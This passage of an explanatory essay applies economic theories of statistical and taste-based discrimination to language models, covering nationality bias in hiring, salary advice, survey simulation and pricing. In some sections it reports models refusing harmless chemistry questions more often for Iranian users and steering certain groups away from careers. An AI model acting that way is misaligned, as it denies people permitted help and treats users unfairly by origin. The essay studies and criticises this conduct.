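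A group can also lose because its signals are noisier, which was Phelps's other case. A hiring agent might read foreign résumés less reliably than domestic ones. If both groups of applicants average 50 with a variance of 400, but the noise variance is 400 for domestic applicants and 1,200 for foreign ones, then γ is 0.5 for domestic applicants and 0.25 for foreign ones. When two applicants score 90, the agent estimates 70 for the domestic one and 60 for the foreign one. At a score of 10, the foreign applicant gets the higher estimate, 40 to 30, but that doesn't help if the employer interviews only people near the top. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026), from the French company Malt, found a pattern of this sort in a language model acting as a recruiter. The model showed little average discrimination against minority groups, but it weighted the same signs of productivity differently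 for different groups.

### Why behavior doesn't reveal the source

Bohren and colleagues use the same model to show why prejudice, accurate beliefs and inaccurate beliefs can look alike. An employer hires anyone whose estimated productivity meets a threshold. An employer who dislikes a group sets a higher threshold for its members, while one who believes the group is less productive, accurately or not, gives them lower estimates. In both cases, the group's members need a higher score to get hired.

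In one of the paper's numerical examples γ is 0.8, the bar for group A is 6 and the employer believes that group A averages 5. An applicant from group A then needs a score of 6.25, because 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 6.25 = 6. Three different employers would all require 6.75 from group B:

| Employer | Bar for group B | Believed average of group B | Score needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes group B, thinks the groups are equal | 6.4 | 5 | 6.75 |
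| No dislike, low opinion of group B | 6 | 3 | 6.75 |
| Some dislike, slightly low opinion | 6.3 | 4.5 | 6.75 |

An audit that swaps names on applications would give the same result for all three employers. It also couldn't show whether the employer with the low opinion of group B is right. That employer's statistical discrimination is accurate if group B averages 3 and inaccurate if the group averages 4.5.

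Researchers often try to distinguish statistical discrimination from prejudice by comparing decisions with outcomes, such as loan approvals with defaults. If they find that group B averages 4.5 and assume that employers know this, they will calculate a hiring bar of 6.3 for the employer who underestimates the group and whose bar is really 6. They will then mistake the employer's false belief for dislike. Comparing decisions with outcomes can therefore rule out accurate statistical discrimination, but it can't show whether the cause is prejudice or error.

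To tell the two apart, researchers can ask employers what they believe and then work out the bar from their decisions. They can also give employers more scores of the same kind. With one score, both the prejudiced employer and the one with a low opinion of group B require 0.5 points more from group B. With four scores, the prejudiced employer still requires 0.425 points more, but the other requires only 0.125 more. The scores must be of the same kind because an employer who also sees a diploma may trust diplomas more for one group than for the other. Researchers can also tell employers the true averages and see whether their decisions change. An employer who used the belief only to hide dislike probably won't change their decisions.

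Bohren and colleagues tried this in an online experiment. They had 589 people in the United States and India take a 50-question math test. Another 577 people, acting as employers, looked at profiles that listed country of origin, gender and age, along with details such as a favorite movie, and stated the most they would pay for each worker. Their offers averaged 32.85 cents for Indians and 30.71 cents for Americans.

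The Americans had scored slightly higher (37.01 against 36.36, not a significant difference), so the usual comparison with outcomes would have indicated prejudice against Americans. But the employers expected Indians to average 34.80 and Americans 32.08, a gap more than large enough to explain the offers. After they saw the true averages, the Indians' advantage fell by half in the simplest comparison and by about four-fifths when the researchers compared each employer's offers before and after. Most of the discrimination therefore came from mistaken beliefs about scores. Dislike may play a larger role in real offices, since these employers saw only text and knew that researchers were watching.

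### Does a language model fit the theory?

The theory assumes a decision-maker with an aim and some beliefs. It fits fairly well when an employer uses an AI agent to rank applicants, because the aim is the employer's. It is less clear whose aim a chatbot's advice serves. Developers first train a language model to predict text, which rewards it for reproducing whatever people write about Nigerians and pay, true or not. They then train it to give replies that people rate highly, and a deployer may add its own instructions.

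An estimate can be accurate and still serve the wrong person. If employers in a city offer Nigerians lower pay, a low figure may be a good prediction of what a Nigerian user will be offered but bad advice about what to ask for. Nobody can judge whether the model is accurate without specifying what it is supposed to estimate.

Whether a model's associations count as beliefs depends partly on how "belief" is defined. *Gender Bias of LLM in Economics* (2024) compares a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, with an employer's beliefs. Both change in response to past data, and biased data skews both. But while an employer's beliefs are about workers, a model's associations come from text about workers and may reflect a group's reputation more than the facts. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found that nearly all the models it tested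 associated dialect speakers with traits people commonly attribute to them, such as being uneducated and being friendly.

Such associations are also widespread. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) had 19 models from nine organizations in the United States, Europe and China rate texts in African American and standard English. All 19 rated the writers of African American English as less educated and less hireable, and 16 rated them as less intelligent. This weakens Aigner and Cain's argument that competition will eliminate mistakes. They acknowledged an exception when every employer makes the same error, and employers may come close to meeting it even if they buy models from different companies.

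A model can also form a false association during a task. *AI Doesn't Just Inherit Hiring Bias, It Invents New Ones* (Flanagan, 2026) describes an experiment in which a language model filled jobs in an imaginary city with four invented ethnic groups, all equally likely to succeed. One member of a group called the Aima failed as a doctor by chance. The model then began to steer other Aima applicants away from medicine, which kept it from getting the evidence that would have corrected the association. This is inaccurate statistical discrimination with no history of prejudice. In hiring experiments of this type, models also became less biased when researchers gave them more personal information about the applicants, as one would expect if something like a belief caused the bias.

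A taste for discrimination is harder to attribute to a model. The encyclopedia entry *Discrimination, Taste For* reports Deborah Figart and Ellen Mutari's objection to Becker that impersonal entities such as corporations have no desire to keep their distance from anyone. A language model presumably has no such desire either, but it could act on other people's tastes, acquired for example through training on human ratings.

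In that kind of training, people compare replies to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce replies that this second model scores highly. Suppose the raters' scores are

quality + b,

where b depends on the user's group and has nothing to do with quality. Bohren and colleagues include a similar term in their employer's payoff to represent taste. The scoring model sees only the total, so it can learn b as if it were part of quality. If raters are more comfortable with cautious replies when a user says she is from Iran, the chatbot will learn to be more cautious with Iranians and less useful to them. The raters are in the position of Becker's prejudiced customers, and a developer that pleases them may not lose any business by it.

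There is evidence that alignment, the training that fits a model to human preferences, changes how models treat groups, though the evidence concerns race, gender and disability rather than nationality. Wang, Shen and Thaler tested 27 models on 177 occupations in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*. The models favored female and Black candidates over comparable male and White ones, and disfavored disabled candidates. Alignment increased the advantage of female candidates by 396%, the advantage of Black candidates by 413%, and the disability penalty by 152%. Knowledge at Wharton's *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models* reports a similar preference for women and people of color in another study, and suggests that developers may have overcorrected. Economists would count a preference for a group as a taste too, even if it comes from a concern for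 fairness.

Some nationality-conditioned behavior involves neither a taste nor a belief. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) discusses a complaint by the sociologists Mario Small and Devah Pager that economists overlook institutional discrimination, which can work through an organization's ordinary rules. The web search tool that places users in the United States by default is a small example, since it misplaces a user in Beirut without anyone disliking her or estimating anything about her.

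### Classifying the five cases

Choosing a currency format by country is statistical discrimination, and it is accurate and nearly harmless. Almost everyone in India pays in rupees, so rupees are the best guess for a user there. If the guess is wrong, as it might be for an American on vacation in Goa, the user can ask for dollars.

The values case differs from the currency case because people in any one country vary far more in their views on family duty than in the currency they use. A user who has described her job offer and her aging parents has also given the model information about her own situation. If the model infers from her Arabic that she puts family first and shifts its advice a lot, it probably gives her group too much weight, which is inaccurate statistical discrimination. Jeripity Venkata's finding that advice for users in Japan was more collectivist than Japanese survey answers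 points to that kind of error. But if Arabic prompts just lead the model to draw on what Arabic writers say, it hasn't estimated anything about her, and the economic categories don't apply.

A lower salary figure for a user with a Nigerian name is most likely inaccurate statistical discrimination as well. Wages in Nigeria are lower than in Seattle, but the user has an offer in Seattle, and software engineers there who have Nigerian names are not a random sample of Nigerians. The model would be making the same mistake as the employer who doesn't realize that her applicants are unusually able. The name also adds little information beyond the other details in the prompt.

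In the refusal case, the hidden trait would be an intention to misuse the answer. Hardly anyone who asks an ordinary chemistry question has one, in Iran or elsewhere, so even a real difference between countries should barely change the estimate. That leaves an exaggerated belief or a taste acquired from raters as the explanation for the refusals. Poole-Dayan and colleagues' results fit a belief somewhat better, because Claude refused poorly educated foreigners much more often than highly educated ones, which could happen if information about the person offset the belief. But education is a different kind of information from the question itself, so this doesn't rule out a taste. A better test would ask either one or five harmless questions before the chemistry question and check whether the gap in refusals between Iranian and American users is smaller after five.

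The low scores in the screening case could come from any of the three sources. A landlord's dislike of foreigners could enter through the instructions, or the model could have false associations about a country or read foreign diplomas less reliably. The employer or landlord may also claim that the low scores are accurate, but this is hard to check because they only see how the people they accepted turned out. An employer would have to hire some low-scoring applicants to find out how they perform.

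## How much a country predicts about a person

How accurately someone's country predicts a trait depends on how much the trait varies between countries compared with how much it varies within them. Survey researchers have measured both kinds of variation.

### The variance share

Take people's answers to a question such as how important it is to live near family. Part of the variance comes from differences between national averages (call it B). The rest comes from differences among compatriots (W, the V of the signal model). The share that lies between countries is

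B / (B + W),

which statisticians call the intraclass correlation. It is 0 if every country has the same average and 1 if all compatriots give the same answer. It is also the fraction by which knowing a person's country reduces the mean squared error of a guess about them. In the earlier example of two countries with averages of 45 and 55 and a standard deviation of 20 within each, B is 25 and W is 400, so the share is about 6%.

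Even a much larger share would leave a lot of overlap. If country accounted for 20% of the variance in answers, the averages of two equally large countries would be one within-country standard deviation apart. If the answers follow a bell curve in each country, a random person from the lower-scoring country would outscore a random person from the other about 24% of the time.

### Values and preferences

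*Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) pooled 558 studies of work-related values. The studies followed psychologist Geert Hofstede's framework, which measures individualism, acceptance of unequal power, competitiveness and unease about uncertainty. Across 32 countries and regions, differences between countries accounted for 16% to 21% of the variance in these values, and differences within countries accounted for the rest.

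The share for individuals is probably lower, because the data points were sample averages, which hide the differences among the people in each sample. Hofstede found that country accounted for 4.2% of the variance in answers to his survey, but noise in single answers lowers that figure.

Other facts about people predicted some values better than country did. Occupation, in only seven categories, accounted for about half of the variance in acceptance of unequal power. Individualism followed wealth more than geography, with poorer people more collectivist. A model that treats a Nigerian as likely to put family first may therefore be using nationality as a rough proxy for income, which would be inaccurate for a well-paid engineer from Lagos.

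Economic preferences show a similar pattern. In *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018) measured patience, willingness to take risks, reciprocity, altruism and trust among 80,000 people in 76 countries. They found substantial differences between countries and larger differences within them.

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, used three sets of surveys. The largest, the World Values Survey, covered 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more agreement than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. Only conformity values seemed likely to be shared within a country and differ between countries. In Schwartz's scheme, conformity includes honoring one's parents, so a person's country may predict their views on family duty better than it predicts most of their values.

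A country's average answers can even fit foreigners better than its own people. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* compares 517 Chinese and 515 American participants on a questionnaire about moral concerns such as loyalty and fairness. The Chinese average was slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese participants' answers. On the World Values Survey's ethical questions, the Chinese average fit Chinese participants better.

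Country matters more on some questions than on others. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) compared the answers of 50,116 people in the European Social Survey, which covers 30 countries, with those of ten commercial language models. They told the models nothing about the respondents. They scored how close each person's answers were to each model's, then tried to predict the scores from the person's country and 15 other facts, including age, education, income and religion.

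Country alone explained between 7.3% and 27.8% of the variance in these scores, depending on the model, which was roughly as much as the 15 other facts together, or more. Together, country and the other facts explained more than either did alone, up to 42.8%. The gaps between countries hardly changed when the researchers reweighted each country's respondents to a common mix of backgrounds, so differences in the makeup of national populations didn't account for them. This is evidence against treating country as merely a stand-in for wealth or schooling.

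However, on 21 questions about basic values, such as how much a person resembles someone who values tradition, country explained much less for most of the models. Wightman and colleagues suggest that the wider set of questions may also reflect a country's political climate and media. The scores measure distance from a model, not the values themselves, so two people who disagree with a model in opposite directions can get the same score.

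### Where country predicts well

Country predicts best where an institution imposes the same thing on everyone. Tax law, voltage, official units and the dates of public holidays vary little or not at all within most countries, so the variance share is close to 1. Language is nearly as predictable in Japan but not in Switzerland. Taras and colleagues allow that country may be the best proxy for language and customs, though a poor one for values. Customs can still vary within a country, because which public holidays a person celebrates depends on religion and family.

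Most of these facts depend on where someone lives, not on citizenship. The surveys also mostly classify people by residence, so their figures don't show how well citizenship or birthplace predicts the values of someone who has moved. The link may be weaker for those people.

### Models that answer for the country

If most variation lies within countries, then when a model knows a user's country and a dozen other facts, the other facts should change its estimate. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) tested whether they do. Silicon sampling means using a language model in place of survey respondents. Wang took 685 people from each of the 30 countries in the European Social Survey, described each person to a model, and had it answer 42 questions as that person. The models were Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which are both small and now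 old.

Wang compared the model's answers with people's real ones, both between countries and within them. For each question, one correlation measured whether the model's 30 national averages rose and fell with the true averages. Another measured whether, within a country, the model predicted higher scores for the people who had actually given higher scores.

When Qwen was given only a respondent's age and gender, the median correlation for national averages was −0.03. Adding the country raised it to 0.52, the same as giving the country alone. A full profile of 20 facts, including education, income and politics, gave 0.44. At the individual level, the median correlation never exceeded 0.028 for either model. A simple regression on five demographic facts reached 0.210, so the profiles contained information that the models did not use. Wang repeated a run and found that 95% of the model's variation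 within countries was random.

To check that the country's name was responsible, Wang then gave every respondent a wrong one and changed nothing else in the profile. If the model had been working out national averages from people's ages, jobs and incomes, the wrong name would have made no difference. On questions with an ordinary answer scale, the median correlation with the respondents' real countries was 0.56 with the right name, 0.40 with no name and 0.34 with the wrong one. The median drop from no name to a wrong name was 0.096, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.003 to 0.142. The wrong name therefore lowered the correlation, though the interval only just excludes zero. It didn't make the answers resemble those of the named country much, probably because other facts in the profile still pointed to the real one.

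The restriction to ordinary scales matters because the model often ranked countries backward on reverse-coded questions, where a higher number means less agreement. On whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, the correlation was −0.82. Labeling both ends of the scale in words largely fixed this, so the reversals came from misreading the scale rather than from false beliefs about countries.

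In *Necessary for What?*, Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) used the same kind of swap on whole profiles to study which demographic details a model needs to stand in for a survey respondent. Their data covered 1,000 people from a Pew survey on inequality and 1,513 from a survey on national identity, all in the United States. They tested 11 open models on both surveys and three commercial models on the Pew survey only. Each model saw eight of a person's earlier answers, along with that person's own 15-item profile, someone else's profile, or no profile.

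When the researchers shuffled the profiles so that each person was paired with somebody else's, the open models' answers followed the profile more than the person. Among the Pew respondents, people with incomes of $100,000 or more were 45 percentage points more likely than those earning $30,000 to $50,000 to own stocks or funds outside a retirement account. With shuffled profiles, the typical model showed a gap of 51 points between people it was told were rich and people it was told were not, but only 2 points between people who actually were rich and people who were not.

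Ethnic origin produced some of the worst results. Even with the correct profiles, the typical model showed almost none of the real differences in attitude between origin groups. When the models did show a clear difference, they got its direction wrong almost half the time. Six of the 11 models portrayed respondents of Mexican origin as less likely than those of English origin to consider American ancestry important for being truly American, when they were actually more likely to. A statistical model fitted to other people's answers reversed none of the differences by ethnic origin, so the survey data didn't justify the AI models' mistakes.

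### Do models exaggerate national differences?

Models that rely on stereotypes would probably exaggerate, and some do. *From Anger to Joy* (2025) had four models play personas of 110 nationalities and asked what emotion each persona would feel in various situations. In one example, the American persona felt anger and the Zambian persona felt sadness. The study concluded that the models overgeneralize cultural norms.

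But in larger comparisons with survey data, models make countries look too similar. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) used ratings from more than 25,000 people in 90 societies of 150 situations, such as flirting or reading a newspaper in various settings. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro underestimated differences between societies by more than half. They also poorly predicted which societies were stricter about which behaviors, with average correlations of 0.23 to 0.33. Their predictions were better for kissing and flirting, perhaps because people write more about those differences. Similarly, in *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025), the effect of country on life satisfaction ranged from −2.1 to +1.0 in real data but mostly stayed between −0.5 and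 +0.5 in the models' predictions.

Both errors are false beliefs about groups, so either can make a model an inaccurate statistical discriminator. Let k be the spread of the model's national averages divided by the real spread, and let r be the correlation between the two sets of averages. If the model has the worldwide average right, a guess based on its average for the person's country has a mean squared error of

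W + B(1 + k² − 2kr),

compared with W + B for a guess that ignores country. Using country therefore helps only if k is less than 2r. A model that ranks and spaces countries perfectly (r = 1) but more than doubles the gaps between them does worse than one that ignores country. If it thinks that the two countries in the earlier example average 35 and 65, its error is 500, compared with 425 for ignoring country and 400 for using the true averages. It would treat users from the two countries differently because of a gap that is mostly imaginary.

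Understating the gaps between countries is safer, but not if the model also confuses which countries are high and which are low. Putting Eriksson and colleagues' average figures into the formula gives a rough estimate of how much each model would help. Gemini's estimates would remove about 9% of the error that comes from differences between countries, the two GPT models' about 2%, and Claude's none. For everyday norms, three of the four models would do about as well by using a single worldwide average.

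A model can also rely too much on country by underestimating how much people within a country differ. Suppose its averages for two countries, 45 and 55, are correct, but it uses a variance of 100 within each country when the true variance is 400. After one remark with a noise variance of 400, it should give the remark and the country average equal weight, but it will give the country average 80%. If two users, one from each country, both have a true value of 60, their estimates will average 48 and 56, a gap of 8 points instead of the 5 that the correct variance would produce.

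There is good evidence that models make this error. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) found that when models played people from a given country, their answers varied much less than real people's. In Wang's figures, Qwen with full profiles reproduced about 28% of the real spread between countries. It reproduced about 59% of the real spread within countries, but only about 13% once the random part is removed. On this rough comparison, differences between people from the same country shrank more than differences between countries.

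Some labels have little effect on how models portray people. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 1,144 invented characters with 26 traits each. Political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variance in the characters' moral judgments.

### Country as a first guess

An assistant that knows only a user's country may do better by using it than by assuming that everyone is average, or American. The jump from −0.03 to 0.52 in Wang's study shows that even small models contain some information about national attitudes. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) likewise found that some models' answers preserved a meaningful part of the real variation among the 27 EU countries without being calibrated to do so.

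Adding education, work and income to the country's name lowered the correlation for national averages. Wang concedes that relying on country could be a sensible use of the most informative cue, but a model that weighted cues by their value wouldn't get worse when given more useful ones. Wang also found that averaging the real survey results of a country's neighbors, without a language model, gave a better first guess. Its typical error was 0.056 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.180 for Qwen.

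A first guess should also lose influence as the user says more. In the study by Wang, Shan and Ku, once the typical open model had seen eight of a person's answers, adding that person's full demographic profile improved its individual predictions by only 3% in one survey and 1% in the other. Those profiles described people within one country, so the result doesn't measure what knowing the country would add.

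## Who gains and who loses when origin is used as a signal

If origin improves estimates even slightly, an economist can argue that decision-makers should be free to use it. The argument is about efficiency, which here means everyone's gains minus everyone's losses in money, regardless of who gets them. It has four premises:

1. Knowing where a person comes from makes estimates about them more accurate.
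2. The decision-maker can't get the same improvement as cheaply in another way, such as by asking.
3. More accurate estimates lead to decisions that create more value in total, not just more for the decision-maker.
4. The differences between groups would exist whether or not anybody acted on them.

If all four are true, using origin increases total value and a ban on it wastes some.

Language models often estimate national averages inaccurately. On everyday norms, for example, Claude's estimates were no more useful than a single worldwide average. A chatbot can also usually ask the user directly. In the earlier example of two countries, one remark from the user improved the estimate far more than knowing the country did. Employers have a harder time getting reliable information, because applicants have reasons to exaggerate and good tests cost money.

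Whether accuracy creates value depends on the decision. An employer who can tell more easily which applicants can do a job will hire fewer people who can't. But suppose an engineer with a Nigerian name is negotiating her salary. She would accept $120,000 and the employer would pay up to $150,000, so any salary in between makes both of them better off. A good estimate of her minimum lets the employer keep more of the $30,000 difference without making it any larger. A chatbot that persuades her to ask for less has the same effect.

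### Expectations that come true

The assumption that group differences would exist regardless of employers' beliefs can be wrong even when those beliefs are accurate. Coate and Loury's *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (1993) models Arrow's idea that employers' low expectations can discourage a group's members from acquiring skills. The example below uses the simplest version of the model with invented numbers.

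A better job is worth $20,000 to any worker, but only trained workers can do it well. Training costs are spread evenly among workers, from nothing to $40,000. An employer gains $10,000 by promoting a trained worker and loses $10,000 by promoting an untrained one. Employers see only a worker's group and a test result, not whether the worker has trained. Half of trained workers pass the test and half get an unclear result, while 80% of untrained workers fail and 20% get an unclear result.

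Suppose employers expect 40% of Canadians to be trained. Out of 100 Canadians, 20 trained and 12 untrained workers will get unclear results. A worker with an unclear result is probably trained, so employers promote these workers too. Training therefore raises a Canadian's chance of promotion from 20% to 100%, a gain worth $16,000. The 40% of Canadians whose training costs less than that will train.

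Now suppose employers expect only 25% of Nigerians to be trained. Out of 200 Nigerians, 25 trained and 30 untrained workers will get unclear results, so employers turn down everyone with an unclear result. Training then raises a Nigerian's chance of promotion from zero to 50%. That increase is worth $10,000, so only 25% train.

| | Canadians | Nigerians |
|---|---|---|
| Share employers expect to be trained | 40% | 25% |
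| Workers with unclear results | Promoted | Turned down |
| Value of training to a worker | $16,000 | $10,000 |
| Share who train | 40% | 25% |
| Employers' profit per 100 workers | $280,000 | $125,000 |

The two groups started out identical, and employers are right about both. If employers had expected 40% of Nigerians to train, 40% would have, and both the workers and the employers would have been better off. The statistical discrimination is accurate but inefficient. A single employer can't fix this by becoming more generous, because workers who don't know which employer they will meet won't train in response.

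A government could require employers to promote both groups at the same rate. If Nigerians are a small minority, employers will comply by promoting some Nigerians who failed the test. The policy works in this example because training becomes worth $12,800 to a Nigerian, so 32% train in the next round, then 35%, and the share approaches 40%. But Coate and Loury proved that the policy can backfire when more than half of the favored group trains. If 70% of Canadians trained, employers would have to promote so many untrained Nigerians that many Nigerians would see no point in training, and the share who train would settle at 30%.

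Laboratory experiments have been more encouraging. Kidd, Carlin and Pot (2008), in *Experimenting with Affirmative Action*, easily reproduced the outcome in which the stereotype disappears. Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2018), in *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, found that subsidizing firms to hire workers from the disfavored group nearly eliminated discrimination while the subsidies were in force.

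### One adviser for millions of people

A language model that advises millions of people may change what workers expect, whereas each employer in Coate and Loury's theory is too small to do so. If the model steers users with Nigerian names away from engineering, fewer of them will study it, employers will meet fewer qualified Nigerian engineers, and the next model will learn from text in which Nigerian engineers are rare. This can happen even if users don't know about the pattern, because the advice itself discourages them. In Coate and Loury's theory, workers have to anticipate how employers will treat them.

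This is an inference from the theory, because the audits described earlier measured models' replies and didn't follow users to see what they studied or earned. The closest evidence is Flanagan's experiment with the imaginary city, in which a model's own decisions sustained its false association.

The feedback would also have to be strong. Suppose a model suggests salaries $1,000 lower for one group, and 30% of that gap carries over into the group's actual pay. A later model that learned from those salaries would suggest $300 less, and the one after that $90 less, so the gap would fade unless something else sustained it. The gap in the training example lasts because employers switch from promoting everyone with an unclear result to promoting none of them. Yes-or-no advice, such as whether to apply for a course, resembles that switch more than a salary figure does. The model would also have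 to react to origin consistently, and Tonneau and colleagues' results suggest that models often don't.

A developer could also break a stereotype that no single employer could, by making sure its model gives people the same career advice whatever their names.

### Different prices for different countries

Companies also set prices by group. A seller with little competition can make more money by charging more to the group that is less sensitive to price. That is often the richer group, but it could also be a poorer one with few alternatives. In *Monopoly Price Discrimination and Demand Curvature* (2009), Aguirre, Cowan and Vickers analyze when charging groups different prices increases or reduces total value, meaning the seller's profit plus what customers gain by paying less than the product is worth to them.

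Suppose a company sells a translation app that costs nothing to supply to one more customer. At a yearly price of p dollars, (100 − p) thousand people in Norway subscribe, and (60 − p) thousand in Vietnam. If the company has to charge everyone the same price, it makes the most money at $40. If it can set a different price in each country, it charges $50 in Norway and $30 in Vietnam.

| | One price | Two prices |
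|---|---|---|
| Subscribers in Norway | 60,000 | 50,000 |
| Subscribers in Vietnam | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| Company's profit | $3.20 million | $3.40 million |
| Norwegian customers' gain | $1.80 million | $1.25 million |
| Vietnamese customers' gain | $0.20 million | $0.45 million |
| Total value | $5.20 million | $5.10 million |

The company and the Vietnamese customers gain, but the Norwegians lose more than the other two gain together. The company still sells 80,000 subscriptions, but 10,000 of them go to Vietnamese customers who value the app at $30 to $40 instead of to Norwegians who value it at $40 to $50. The economist Arthur Pigou proved in 1920 that this happens whenever demand falls in a straight line as the price rises and the seller would serve both groups at a single price. More generally, total value can't increase unless the company sells more.

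A company will sell more if separate prices let it enter a new market. Suppose only 40 − p thousand people in Vietnam would subscribe at a price of p dollars. A company that had to charge one price in both countries would charge $50 and sell nothing in Vietnam. If it could charge $20 there, it would gain 20,000 subscribers and $400,000 in profit. The new customers would gain $200,000, and no Norwegian would pay more. Even when both countries already have customers, total value can increase if a lower price in one attracts many new buyers and a higher price in the other loses few.

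A seller that guesses a customer's country from a name will sometimes guess wrong. If the app company guesses correctly for two-thirds of the customers in each country, it charges $43.33 to those it guesses are Norwegian and $36.67 to those it guesses are Vietnamese. A third of Vietnamese customers then pay more than the single price of $40, and total value is about $5.19 million. Better guesses would lower it toward $5.10 million. *Good Data and Bad Data* (Farboodi, Haghpanah and Shourideh, 2025) shows that every improvement in the seller's information reduces total value for some kinds of demand, including this one, and increases it for others.

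Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2013), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, considered every way of dividing customers into groups. The results have three obvious limits. Customers can't lose by buying, since they can always refuse. The seller can't earn less than it would with one price, since it can always charge everyone that price. Total value can't exceed what the product is worth to everyone who values it above its cost. Bergemann and colleagues proved that every outcome within those limits is possible with some division of the customers.

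For example, a seller has 300 potential customers for a product that costs nothing to supply. Of these, 100 value it at $10, 100 at $20 and 100 at $30. The most profitable single price is $20.

| How the seller divides customers | Profit | Customers' gain | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group | $4,000 | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| Best grouping for customers | $4,000 | $2,000 | $6,000 |
| Worst grouping for customers | $4,000 | $0 | $4,000 |
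| By exactly what each would pay | $6,000 | $0 | $6,000 |

The best grouping for customers combines everyone who values the product at $10 with half of those who value it at $20 and half of those who value it at $30. The seller earns $2,000 from that group at a price of either $10 or $20, so it can charge $10 without losing revenue. The remaining customers pay $20. The worst grouping combines everyone who values the product at $30 with half of the $10 customers and half of the $20 customers. The seller charges that group $30 and the remaining customers $20, so no buyer pays less than the product is worth to them.

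When a seller uses personal data to set prices, its customers may gain or lose. But no one designed the grouping of customers by country to help or hurt them, and the range of outcomes is narrower when a seller can see only certain characteristics. Under the best grouping, the seller also charges different prices to people who value the product equally, which they might consider unfair. Fairness is one reason a government might restrict such pricing even when it increases total value. EU law restricts some price differences by nationality.

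### Hiding a criminal record

A government can ban decision-makers from using origin or from using other information. Banning other information can make them rely more on origin.

In 2015, "ban the box" laws in New Jersey and New York City stopped employers from asking about criminal records on job applications. The name refers to the checkbox on the form. Supporters hoped the laws would help Black men, who are more likely to have a record. For *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, Agan and Starr (2018) sent employers about 15,000 applications from fictitious young men before and after the bans took effect, for entry-level jobs mostly at chain restaurants and stores. Each employer got a pair of applications, one with a typically Black name and one with a typically White name, and the researchers chose at random which applicants had a felony conviction.

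J-PAL's *Examining Employer Race-based Discrimination Before and After Ban the Box*, a summary by a research center, gives the results for employers that had asked about records. Before the ban, they called back 10.7% of Black applicants, and the rate for White applicants was 0.8 percentage points higher, which was not a significant difference. After the ban, they called back 10.4% of Black applicants, and the rate for White applicants was 4.4 points higher. The gap did not grow in the same way at employers that had never asked, so a general change in hiring doesn't explain it. Agan (2018), in *Criminal Records as a Barrier to Employment*, breaks down the callback rates by record:

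| | Before the ban, with a record | Before the ban, without a record | After the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 8.0% | 13.4% | 10.3% |
| White applicants | 8.7% | 14.1% | 14.8% |

Black men without a record lost the most, and white men with a record gained the most, since employers seem to have assumed these white men didn't have one. If the ban on asking about records changed only what employers knew, a callback rate of 10.3% would be consistent with employers believing that about 57% of Black applicants had a felony conviction. *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination* (Agan and Starr, 2016), an earlier draft, cites an estimate that 25% of the Black population and 6% of everyone else have one. Applicants for these jobs may differ from the whole population, but Agan and Starr also concluded that employers' beliefs were exaggerated.

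Another result suggests that employers weren't reasoning carefully from statistics. Some of the applicants had a GED, an equivalency certificate, instead of a high school diploma. According to J-PAL, a GED predicts a criminal record much better than race does, but employers called back applicants with GEDs just as often as those with diplomas.

The bans' effect on employment is less clear. A widely cited study by Jennifer Doleac and Benjamin Hansen found that the bans reduced employment among young Black and Hispanic men. *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box* (2025) corrected errors in the study's list of laws and found a similar effect in one national survey but no significant effect in a larger one. The economics website EconoFact reports a similar effect from bans on credit checks, which it says reduced the rate at which Black job seekers found work by 7% to 16%.

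Something similar could happen with nationality. If an employer's AI agent couldn't see whether applicants had a work permit, it might mark down those with foreign names instead. Telling it who has a permit would then help the foreign applicants who have one.

### Hiding origin

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue in *Algorithmic Fairness* that hiding race from an algorithm, as many people would rather do with origin, can hurt the people this is meant to protect. They think someone who cares about fairness should still want the most accurate predictions, and should pursue fairness in how they use them, for example by setting different cutoffs for different groups.

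To see how blinding can hurt, suppose a company gives engineers a timed test in English. Domestic applicants' scores match their ability, but foreign applicants score 10 points below their ability because they read English more slowly. A foreign applicant with an ability of 68 scores 58. A program with access to her origin can add the 10 points back. A blind program ranks her below a domestic applicant who scored 60, so the company hires a weaker engineer and she misses out on the job.

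Kleinberg and colleagues found a similar effect in college admissions data. As Inside Higher Ed explains, the same test score could correspond to different college grades for Black and White students, and only an algorithm that knew a student's race could account for this. That algorithm admitted a more diverse class, and fewer students who went on to get low grades, than a race-blind algorithm did.

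However, knowing origin doesn't always help the disadvantaged group. As the signal model showed, even accurate estimates put members of a group with a lower average below equally able people from other groups. Kleinberg and colleagues would fix that with a lower cutoff for that group, but the decision-maker has to want this and the law has to allow it. *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) treats the policymaker and the private designer of an algorithm as having separate aims. An employer that cares only about profit may use the better predictions without lowering the cutoff.

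The data can also be biased. College grades at least measure how students performed after admission. If a company trains its program on past ratings from managers who underrated foreigners, showing the program who is foreign may help it copy that prejudice more precisely. Someone could correct for the bias afterward only if they knew how large it was.

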